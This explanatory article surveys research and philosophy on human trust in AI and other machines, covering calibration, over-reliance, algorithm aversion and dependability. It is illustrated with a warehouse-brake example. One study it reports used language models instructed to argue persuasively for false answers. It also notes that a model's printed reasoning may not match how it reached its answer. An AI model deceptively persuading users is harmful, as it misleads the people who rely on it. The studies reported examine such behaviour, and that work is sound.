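# Trust in AI: human confidence, reliable machine processes, and safe operation in changing environments

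## Confidence in a machine and the reliability of a machine

Psychologists, philosophers and engineers all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They examine how people decide to leave a task to a machine, how often the machine then does it properly, and whether the people had good reason for their decision. The machines range from ships' autopilots and driverless cars to software built on language models, which are programs that produce text and, increasingly, take actions on a computer. Much of this work relies on distinguishing a person's confidence in a machine from how often the machine fails, which depends on the machine and the place where it works. Either can change without the other. For example, users may still feel safe with a machine that is wearing out, or stay wary of one that has improved.

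People's confidence in a machine can differ from its reliability, as a hypothetical warehouse shows. Self-driving carts move pallets along lanes that workers also cross, and each cart has an automatic brake that should stop it before it touches anyone in its path. If someone steps in front of a cart 40 times a day, that happens 10,000 times in a year of 250 working days. A good brake might fail once in those 10,000 times, or about once a year, while a bad one might fail once in 20, or twice a day. Workers may have high or low confidence in either brake.

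| | Brake fails about once a year | Brake fails about twice a day |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Workers cross in front of the cart, and it nearly always stops | Workers cross in front of the cart, and it soon hits someone |
| **Low confidence** | Workers wait for the cart to pass or switch it off, and the warehouse loses the benefit | Workers keep clear until someone repairs the brake |

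Confidence in the bad brake does more damage than the brake would alone, because the workers drop their own precautions, such as looking before they step out. Human-factors researchers call this misuse, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described as overreliance on automation that can lead to failures of monitoring. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a real example. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

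Distrust of the good brake injures nobody directly, so its effects are easier to overlook. Goods arrive late, and the manager may go back to carts with human drivers, who may well hit more people than the automatic carts did. This is usually called disuse. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the gains the controllers offered.

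Even when a person's confidence matches a machine's failure rate, the match may be luck. A worker might trust the good brake only because the cart carries a green light. If the company later fits the bad brake behind the same light, he will be just as confident. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill makes a related complaint about research on trust. She points out that trust is valuable when people place it in what deserves it and harmful when they do not, yet many studies, such as opinion polls, record the attitude without assessing whether it is well placed. A poll in which nine out of ten workers expressed confidence in the brake would do little to help a newcomer decide whether to cross.

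### Attitude, act and property

Human confidence is a person's attitude that a machine will do what is needed. Reliance is acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it. The two often go together, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, warns against treating a measure of one as a measure of the other. Questionnaires measure the attitude, while records of whether people accept or reject the advice measure reliance. People can also rely on a system they don't trust because they have no choice. For example, a worker whose only route to the exit crosses the cart lane relies on the carts' brakes every evening, even if he doubts they will work.

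Philosophers disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for people's attitude toward machines. Some hold that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, as Karen Jones does in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. The term "human confidence" refers to that attitude without settling the dispute.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that would justify relying on it, whether or not anyone does. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists such properties for AI. Validity and reliability are a necessary condition and the base for the others, which include safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. NIST adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest of these properties, so high reliability does not make up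 for a system leaking its users' medical records.

### What a claim of reliability has to state

Reliability is the probability that a process performs its intended function for a stated period or number of uses under stated conditions. The process here is the whole chain from input through computation to output or action. For the warehouse brake, it includes the camera, the program that interprets its images, the valve, the brake pads and the grip of the tyres on the floor. Worn pads make this process unreliable even if the program is perfect.

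An AI system can fail even when no single component appears to have failed in isolation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing to the equipment. A test of the language model alone would have missed the problem.

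Standards bodies agree closely on what a reliability claim must contain. The international standard that NIST uses defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The definition from the engineering association IEEE, which *Overview and Challenges of Ambient Systems* (2020) reproduces, also includes required functions, stated conditions and a specified period. A claim that omits any of these has no definite meaning. For example, "this brake is 99.9% reliable" doesn't specify the period or the conditions.

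It does not define success. The brake might have to stop the cart before it touches a person, or only slow it to walking pace. A written specification can get this wrong too. If it requires the cart to stop for anyone standing in the lane, and the cart hits a worker kneeling to tie a shoe, the brake has failed at its purpose even though it met its specification. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), whose vocabulary many engineers still use, counts this as a failure and warns that people may recognise such failures only afterwards, from the consequences. The problem is harder with general-purpose AI because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, there is no specification to verify it against. Anyone making a claim about reliability must first choose a task and decide what counts as a failure, including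 whether a refusal to answer does. For Pan and colleagues, a system that detects a gap in its own reasoning and passes the question to a human has behaved reliably, even though it has produced no answer.

The sentence also doesn't give a period or a number of uses. If 99.9% is the chance of success each time someone steps in front of the cart, the warehouse should expect ten failures in a year with 10,000 such occasions. If it is the chance that a cart gets through the whole year without a failure, a warehouse with a thousand carts should expect one of them to fail that year. The natural unit varies among AI systems. Pan and colleagues suggest miles for cars, and hours of work or calls to software tools for other systems. They also use records of test drives in California from December 2017 to November 2019, in which four companies' cars dropped out of self-driving mode 479 times. Ranking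 the companies by their totals gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

The figure also comes without its test conditions, which may have been dry concrete, daylight and people who walked upright. Engineers call the stated conditions within which a system should work its operating envelope. Outside it, the 99.9% may still be true, but nobody has given a reason to believe it. Changes inside the machine matter too. Pan and colleagues hold that engineers must retest the affected parts after a change to a model, its instructions or its tools, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

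### Reliability, safety and predictability

A brake that locks on the first day and never releases is useless, but it is safe because its failure leaves the cart standing still. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, including when the machine fails at its task. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Designers apply this idea when they build a brake that clamps shut if the power goes out. The cart then stands idle more often, which illustrates the conflict between safety and availability that Avižienis and colleagues also acknowledge. Even the locked brake is safe only in some contexts, since a cart stuck across a fire exit is a hazard.

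A machine can also be reliable but unsafe, and this case is more dangerous to overlook. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has worked on software in hazardous systems for about forty years, gives two examples in Communications of the ACM. A gun works equally well whether someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from himself, or in a crowded mall, but firing it in the mall is unsafe. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while polluting the land around it. She concludes that a reliability figure cannot replace a safety assessment, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because of how the components interact.

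An average can also hide rare, severe failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes an overall score for AI agents, meaning language-model systems that act through software tools. It leaves safety out of the score and treats it as a separate constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look good on average.

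Predictability is the degree to which one can tell in advance when and how a machine will succeed or fail. For example, one brake might fail at random once in every thousand uses, or ten times a year, while another works perfectly on a dry floor and fails every time on a wet one. If the floor is wet for one use in a hundred, the second brake fails a hundred times a year. But the warehouse can park the carts whenever the floor is wet, and then the second brake causes no accidents, while the random one still causes ten a year. Parking the carts in effect narrows the operating envelope to dry floors, where the second brake is highly reliable.

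Rabanser and colleagues generalize from this, preferring systems that fail in expected ways over systems that fail rarely but unpredictably. Predictable failures are better only if someone can act on the prediction. If the cause is a film of oil that nobody can see, or if the carts have to run in all weather, the warehouse is better off with the brake that fails at random ten times.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with six imaginary driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is. For two of the others, forecasting the result would take a very complicated formula, if there is a pattern at all. A passenger who knows that her car handles bends badly can check the route on a map before she sets off, but she can't predict how the car will perform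 on a particular journey from the average alone.

Some evidence suggests that people use what they know about when a machine fails. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which participants fought simulated battles alongside an AI that the researchers had rigged to stop attacking in certain situations. For example, it stopped when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who worked out a trigger like this could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI.

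It is less clear whether people will pay for predictability. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, because they are more surprising, but bids did not differ significantly between the two patterns (23 cents against 25), possibly because both were about equally easy to notice. No group saw errors scattered at random, so the experiment does not show how much people would mind a tool whose errors have no pattern.

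### Trust that someone can justify

Engineers use the term "dependability" to cover reliability, safety and several related properties. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". Trust is an attitude that people have, but the word "justifiably" ties it to a justification that has to come from what the system is like and from what people know about it. Jean-Claude Laprie's 1985 definition already included "justifiably", though it referred to reliance rather than trust.

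According to *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), a textbook by Sommerville equates dependability with the extent to which users trust a critical system. Unlike Laprie's definition, this one doesn't require the trust to be justified. The warehouse could therefore make its bad brake more dependable in Sommerville's sense by persuading users to trust it, whereas Laprie's definition would require repairing the brake.

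Engineers must make a machine reliable and also give people good reason to rely on it. Avižienis and colleagues divide engineering methods between these two tasks. Preventing faults, and building systems that tolerate the faults that remain, give a system the ability to deliver good service. Finding and removing faults, and forecasting how many are left, are ways to reach confidence in that ability. If an excellent brake had no test records, its users would lack a good reason to rely on it.

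The same paper gives a second definition of dependability that does not mention trust. It is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This is easier to check because every real system fails sometimes, and the definition includes a threshold for those failures. But somebody has to set that threshold. One failed stop a year may be acceptable for a cart that moves at walking pace and has a rubber bumper, but not for a loaded forklift.

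### Programmed and learned machines

What counts as a good reason for confidence in a machine depends partly on how it came to behave as it does. A programmed brake follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as braking the cart if a sensor detects an object within three metres. An inspector can read that rule and notice that it makes no allowance for a wet floor. A learned brake's behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers, often millions of them, inside a large mathematical function. Developers supply camera images of lanes with and without people, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the examples. The developers choose the images and write the procedure, but nobody writes the rule that the finished system uses to tell a crouching worker from a stack of boxes, or can simply read that rule from the parameters.

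A trained AI system's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from. NIST's *Measure*, a guide to testing AI, lists this dependence and new kinds of failure among the differences from traditional software. Pan and colleagues contrast such systems with expert systems, an older form of AI whose rules of inference people could inspect. A modern language model can print what looks like its reasoning, but the printed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

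Readable rules do not guarantee safety. In Communications of the ACM, Leveson attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements that programmers implemented correctly. Still, an inspector who can read the rules can look for what they leave out. For a brake whose behavior is learned, she depends much more on records of how it has behaved, and those records cover only the floors, lighting and people that someone thought to include in the tests.

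## How people come to trust a machine, and whether their trust follows its reliability

A new worker in the warehouse must decide whether to step in front of a cart long before he knows how its brake works. Lee and See argue that trust matters most in such cases, where a machine is too complex for its users to understand fully and no written procedure covers the situation. By their definition, trust always involves an uncertain outcome and some chance of harm.

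### What trust rests on

People base their trust in a machine on what it does, how it works and what it is for. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. They use "process" more narrowly than engineers do, to mean only the machine's methods. A worker who has watched the cart stop 200 times knows something about its performance. If he learns that the brake depends on a camera, he knows something about its process, and may suspect that it works poorly in dim light. If he hears that the manufacturer designed the brake to keep carts from hitting shelves, he knows something about its purpose, and has a reason not to count on it to protect him.

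According to Lee and See, trust that rests on several of these supports tends to be stable, while trust that rests on only one can be fragile. A worker who has seen 200 good stops but knows nothing else about the brake may give up on it after one bad stop, while a colleague who knows that the camera lens was dirty that day may not. Workers also hear about the carts from each other before they encounter one, and Lee and See count reputation and gossip among the influences on initial trust.

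Three terms describe how well a person's trust matches what a machine can do. Calibration is how closely the two match overall, so a worker who expects a machine's brake to work 99 times in 100 when it works 95 times is poorly calibrated. (Engineers also use the word for a machine's stated confidence in its own answers, which is a separate matter.) Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when capability changes. A worker shows low resolution if he rates his trust at five out of seven for a brake that fails once in 20 uses and six for one that fails once in 10,000, because a 500-fold difference in failure rate changes his trust by only one point. Specificity is how far a person's trust depends on the particular part of the machine or the particular moment. A worker with high specificity might trust the brake but not the steering, and trust the brake less when the floor is wet. A worker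 whose trust is well calibrated on average is still at risk if he trusts the brake as much on a wet floor as on a dry one.

The evidence is mixed on whether trusting people are worse at matching their trust to a machine's reliability. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) with an automated system of constant reliability. People who had scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but they present this only as something to investigate.

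### Impressions, attitudes and actions

People form their impressions of a machine from limited and sometimes irrelevant cues, so an engineer can improve a brake without changing what anyone thinks of it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's impression of its qualities. It also separates that impression from the attitude of trust and from trusting behaviour, such as taking the system's advice. In the standard psychological model, the impression produces the attitude, which produces the behaviour.

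People's impressions of a system, their attitudes towards it and their behaviour often diverge. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, perhaps because new technology made them anxious or the risk seemed high. In a cross-cultural study of moral advice, participants reported less trust in AI advisers than in human ones, yet changed their own judgements about as much after hearing from either. People's ratings of a system's ability also do not perfectly match their ratings of how much they trust it. For example, a worker may judge the brake excellent, still feel uneasy about it, and cross anyway because he is late.

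Many questionnaires blur these distinctions. Everett and colleagues point out that scales often combine questions about whether people trust a system with questions about whether it is reliable, and one widely used scale has items on both the system's reliability and its integrity. Scores also depend on who is answering. One systematic review they cite found average trust in AI ranging from about 47 out of 100 in Spain to about 80 in Malaysia, though some of that gap may come from differences in sampling or in how people use rating scales.

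### Counting good and bad reliance

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do with advice. Suppose that a program examines the brake pads on the warehouse's carts and advises an inspector either to keep or to replace each pair. Over 100 decisions, the advice is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Over-reliance is the share of the wrong advice that the inspector accepts, and under-reliance is the share of the right advice that she rejects. Here are three inspectors who receive the same advice:

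| Inspector | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 | 12 | 60% | 10% | 80 |
| Ben | 80 | 4 | 20% | 0% | 96 |
| Carla | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 |

Ana and Ben each accept 84 pieces of advice, and both might rate their trust at six out of seven on a questionnaire. But Ben accepts only a third as much wrong advice as Ana. Carla accepts four pieces of advice in five, at random, so her rate of reliance matches the program's 80% accuracy. She would have made 12 more correct decisions by accepting everything. Matching the overall rate is little use to someone who can't tell which advice is wrong. If that person also can't beat 80% accuracy on their own, their best policy is to accept everything, even though this means accepting all the wrong advice, an over-reliance of 100%.

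Higher scores on a trust questionnaire can go with less under-reliance on a machine but more over-reliance. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found this pattern among 199 people who answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. In their statistical model, people whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. More trusting people apparently accepted more of the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, however, so the task may have influenced their scores.

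Counting how often people accept advice also has a weakness, because a person who agrees with the advice may have reached the same answer alone. In most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Ten of the experiments focus on cases where the first answer and the advice differed. Researchers then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice.

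### Advisers that are always right, sometimes right or never right

These measures show how people respond to advice, but most of the experiments record separate decisions, not how reliance changes with experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used four preregistered experiments to test whether people learn from an adviser's record. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses before analysing the data.

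Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were so hard that people got only about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or never right. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows the share of participants who chose the adviser's answer after the fifth conversation.

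| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Always right before | Right half the time before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (386 adults), model adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4 (386 adults), human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

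The third experiment gives the clearest comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned people to see the correct answers or not. Among those who saw them, 67% followed the model that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Among those who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages cover only participants who had a conversation. About half of the 420 received a one-line hint instead.

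In the fifth conversation of that experiment, the model argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of, so all four percentages are rates of over-reliance. The 67% had a sensible reason to believe the model, which had been right four times out of four, but that record misled them. With feedback, people learned to base their trust on the model's record, as good calibration requires, but they did not learn to recognise a bad argument from a model with a good record.

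In the first experiment, 61% of participants adopted a model's answer to a fifth question after just seeing it fail on four in a row. The researchers estimated that only about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants had felt very unsure of their own answer to the fifth question. People seem to need some confidence in their own answer before they will act on what they know about the adviser.

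In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants relied heavily on the advisers from the start and did so less only when feedback exposed errors. The researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to trust advisers more as they proved reliable. Even without feedback, participants in the second experiment judged that the always-right model had made fewer errors than the never-right one, but they followed both equally often. In the first experiment, participants rated their likelihood of following the never-right model's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7. Their behaviour minutes earlier had suggested much more trust in it, so a survey alone would have missed most of their over-reliance.

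The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisers. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser defended what the participant already believed. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, who also had to argue for whatever answer the researchers assigned. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the model guessed correctly. The result might be different if the human adviser were an expert, such as a doctor or a physics teacher.

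Several features of the design limit how far the results apply to everyday use. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one session, whereas people may use the same assistant for years. The first three experiments used students at one American university. The fourth used a broader group, but everyone in it got feedback, so the failure to learn without feedback has so far appeared only among students. The advisers also argued for false answers on purpose, and an assistant's unintended mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

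### Following a failed robot, abandoning a good forecaster

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had each participant follow a robot guide in an ordinary task, then set off fire alarms and filled the place with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half of them had watched it navigate badly minutes before. In follow-up studies, only an error during the emergency itself stopped people from following the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that even then, some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. The researchers acknowledged that participants may have guessed that the fire wasn't real, followed out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it.

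Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) conclude in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done from their application files. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results, some saw their own predictions compared with the results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each close estimate. The model predicted more accurately than the human in all five studies. Yet people who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

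The findings conflict less if we separate how far reliance falls after an error from how much remains. Dietvorst and colleagues measured how much less willing people were to use a model after seeing it err, while Robinette and colleagues measured whether people still followed a machine after an error. Both effects appeared in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, where four visible failures cut reliance sharply but most people still followed the model.

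The situations also differed in ways that probably matter. The forecasters saw errors in the same task they were about to be paid for, with the true answer beside each one. The robot made its errors on an ordinary walk through a building, and its followers may have assumed that a robot built for emergencies would do better in one. That would fit the finding that errors during the emergency did put some people off. People also need an alternative they believe in before they will stop relying on a machine. The forecasters could use their own judgement, while someone in a smoky corridor may have no better idea than to follow the robot. Nobody has varied all these conditions in one experiment, so this explanation remains a guess, though the difference between confident and unconfident participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues supports it.

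The kind of error also matters. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a series of experiments on AI and human forecasters, found that people's aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error got smaller. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly after errors on tasks that people consider easy, but Anthis and colleagues found no such difference when people bid to use an AI tool for drawing diagrams.

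### Remedies

Designers often add explanations to help users spot bad advice, but the results so far are disappointing. Raees and Papangelis list two common types as having no effect on appropriate reliance, those that show similar examples and those that show which features of a case influenced the output. Their evidence includes an experiment that Cau and Spano published in 2025. Some other experiments found that explanations increased over-reliance.

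The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests a reason. It compared hints, which gave the model's answer with no argument, with conversations, which supplied arguments. Among people without feedback in the first four rounds, arguments raised acceptance of right advice that contradicted them from 25% to 81%, and acceptance of wrong advice from 32% to 48%, so they reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. These comparisons were exploratory, and the model was trying to persuade people rather than explain how it had reached its answer, but a fluent argument can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

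Raees and Papangelis list displaying the machine's uncertainty as having no effect, based on a single experiment. It should still help people tell good advice from bad, provided the displayed figure is accurate. They report better results for second opinions and for "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think about a problem before they accept advice. Since 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, these results may not carry over to radiologists or pilots.

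Access to other sources gives people only limited help in judging a chatbot's answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could search the web with one click, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, depending largely on attitudes they already held. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. Consulting another AI source did, but the effect was statistically significant only when the chatbot was right, so a second AI may be more useful for confirming correct answers than for helping people notice wrong ones.

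Giving people some control over a machine can help if they rely on it too little. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. But control can also lower trust. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes themselves trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All groups thought its accuracy was declining. In a similar task with text, where the corrections were partly a matter of opinion, people thought accuracy was rising. Accuracy was constant in both tasks, so close involvement with a machine evidently does not guarantee an accurate view of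 it.

Of these remedies, telling people promptly whether the advice was right has the strongest evidence, at least for making their reliance follow a machine's record, but it is also the hardest to provide outside a laboratory.

### Why feedback is scarce

People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't already know, as Jones and colleagues point out, so they have trouble noticing its errors. The consequences of dietary or career advice may take years to appear, and their cause is often unclear. An applicant who fails to get a job, for example, cannot tell whether the assistant's changes to her letter were to blame. Some questions, such as who was right in a family quarrel, never get a settled answer. Errors in physical machines can also go unnoticed for a while. The crew of the Royal Majesty got no decisive feedback about their navigation system until the ship ran aground.

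Rare failures also make reliability hard to judge, even when each failure is obvious. If ten warehouse workers share equally the 10,000 occasions a year on which someone steps in front of a cart, each worker does so 1,000 times. He can expect one failure in ten years from a brake that fails once in 10,000 uses, and one a year from a brake that is ten times worse. Even with the worse brake, he has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in a given year, so a year without one is weak evidence of which brake he has. Together, the ten workers would expect one failure a year from the better brake and ten from the worse, so a shared log of failures would be much more informative than any one worker's memory.

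Distrust can keep people from learning whether a machine is reliable. A warehouse worker who always waits for an automated cart to pass never finds out whether it would have stopped for him, so he may distrust a good brake indefinitely. A worker who trusts a bad brake will discover that it is bad, but he may be injured in the process. The warehouse could avoid both problems by testing the brake with dummies a few thousand times and posting the results, though the workers would still have to decide whether to believe whoever ran the test.

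## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

A worker who reads the brake's posted test results depends on both the brake and the engineer who tested it. If the brake fails, as the results warned it occasionally would, he is let down. If he learns that the engineer made up the numbers without running the tests, she has betrayed him, and he can reasonably demand an apology from her, though it would make no sense to demand one from the brake. The philosopher Annette Baier used this difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) to separate trust from mere reliance. On her account, failed trust leaves people betrayed, and not just disappointed as failed reliance does, because they had counted on someone's goodwill towards them.

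Many later philosophers kept the distinction but disagreed about what trust adds. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the debate and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, retell an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley that shows why a record of reliability doesn't supply that factor. A colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day, so you can predict that he will bring them tomorrow. But he never promised to, so if he comes without them, you may be disappointed, but he hasn't wronged you.

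### The argument that AI can only be reliable

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the people and organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that this is a mistake. Ryan starts with three conditions that the main accounts of trust share. A person who trusts someone to do something is confident that they will do it, believes that they are competent, and is vulnerable if they fail to do it. AI can meet all three. For example, a passenger can be confident in a driverless car, the car can be good at driving, and she may get hurt if it crashes.

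The accounts differ over whether the trusted party's motive matters. On the rational account it doesn't, and trusting someone means predicting what they will do. Ryan replies that this describes only reliance. He borrows an example from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal trouble. His staff can predict good treatment from his record. But if they know his reasons, they don't trust him, so he can disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan adds that people can also trust someone more than the record supports, as when they make peace with those who have broken their trust before.

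On the affective account, which follows Baier, the trusted person must act out of goodwill toward the person counting on them. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet this condition, even if programmers make it imitate concern, because it feels nothing and its decisions do not matter to it. On the normative account, the trusted party ought to do the task and deserves blame for failing. They must therefore understand what others expect and be able to answer for falling short, which Ryan says AI cannot do. He concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that people should stop using the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI".

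Ryan's reply to the rational account works only if trust always carries a risk of betrayal. Kelp and Simion doubt this, citing the American motto "In God we trust". Believers who think God is perfectly good see no risk that he will betray them, yet they say they trust him. Ryan also limits his argument to narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks), so his claims about feeling and responsibility would need a separate defence for more general systems.

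The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reaches a similar conclusion but is less interested in the psychology of trust. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), she defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises. AI is a set of software techniques, so it is not a peer. More practically, she argues that no one should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that people remain accountable for it. Developers would record who wrote the code and which data and software libraries they used, test the system before release, and monitor it afterwards. If it caused damage, they would be liable unless they could prove they had taken these steps.

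Some people object that learning systems are too complicated for accountability. Bryson answers that societies have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, though their employees also learn and have brains that are harder to inspect than any software. She is less convincing when she says that we can know how likely an AI system is to perform its assigned task "and only that task". Nobody has fully specified the tasks of a general-purpose assistant, so nobody can calculate that probability. Her case for liability still holds, because a court can make a company pay for a harm even if nobody knew how likely it was.

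### Trustworthiness without feelings

A machine might still count as trustworthy if trustworthiness doesn't require feelings or a capacity for blame. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define it as a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it ought to work, and we can say it is malfunctioning without blaming it.

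On this account, a machine has a design function, which comes from what its designers intended, and an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. For example, people still make knives because earlier knives were useful for cutting. When the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. They imagine a cancer-diagnosis program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the most ordinary tumours. The program works as designed, but it is untrustworthy because such programs exist to find tumours. By the same reasoning, a warehouse brake would be untrustworthy if it met a specification to stop only for people who were standing up.

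The account also gives a reason for the long lists of properties in official guidelines on trustworthy AI. According to Simion and Kelp, a credit-scoring system should be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A complicated diagnostic system may not need to be explainable to patients, since most of them would understand little of the explanation.

Dong-yong Choi objects that having a function does not create an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation applies only when a machine is working normally in normal conditions, so a satellite navigation device that nobody installs breaches no obligation. But this brings their idea of trustworthiness close to engineers' definition of reliability, which also refers to an intended function and stated conditions. The main difference is that a manufacturer cannot make its machine trustworthy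 by writing an easy specification.

Other writers state the expectations explicitly instead of drawing them from a machine's history. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats all human trust in AI as the belief that a particular contract will hold. The contract might concern accuracy, privacy or fairness. It applies only in a given context and implies an obligation on the developer. The paper describes a credit-scoring model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the model is more accurate for some groups of applicants, a loan officer can trust it more for those groups, even though its average accuracy hasn't changed.

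Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to check is to make the system better or worse and see whether people's trust changes. The worker who trusts a brake because of its green light would fail this test, even if the brake were excellent. So would the participants in the adviser experiments who never saw the correct answers, because the adviser's record did not clearly affect how much they relied on it.

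In *How Can AI Be Made Trustworthy?*, an essay in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily, the philosopher Fang Hongqing (2026) bases trustworthiness on a match between competence and commitment. Competence is the ability to do a particular task dependably under particular conditions. Commitments are expectations that people attach to a machine when they design it, deploy it and give it a social role, rather than promises the machine makes. For example, people expect a driverless car to drive safely. If a company advertises a system for a task it cannot do, the system's commitments exceed its competence, and Fang calls such a system untrustworthy.

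### Situations that nobody tested

When a ball rolls into the road, most human drivers slow down because a child may be running after it. A driverless car might treat the ball only as an obstacle and swerve around it without slowing. The philosopher David Danks gives this example in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2017) to show the difference between knowing what a machine will do and knowing why. A passenger who assumed the car reasoned as she does would wrongly expect it to slow down.

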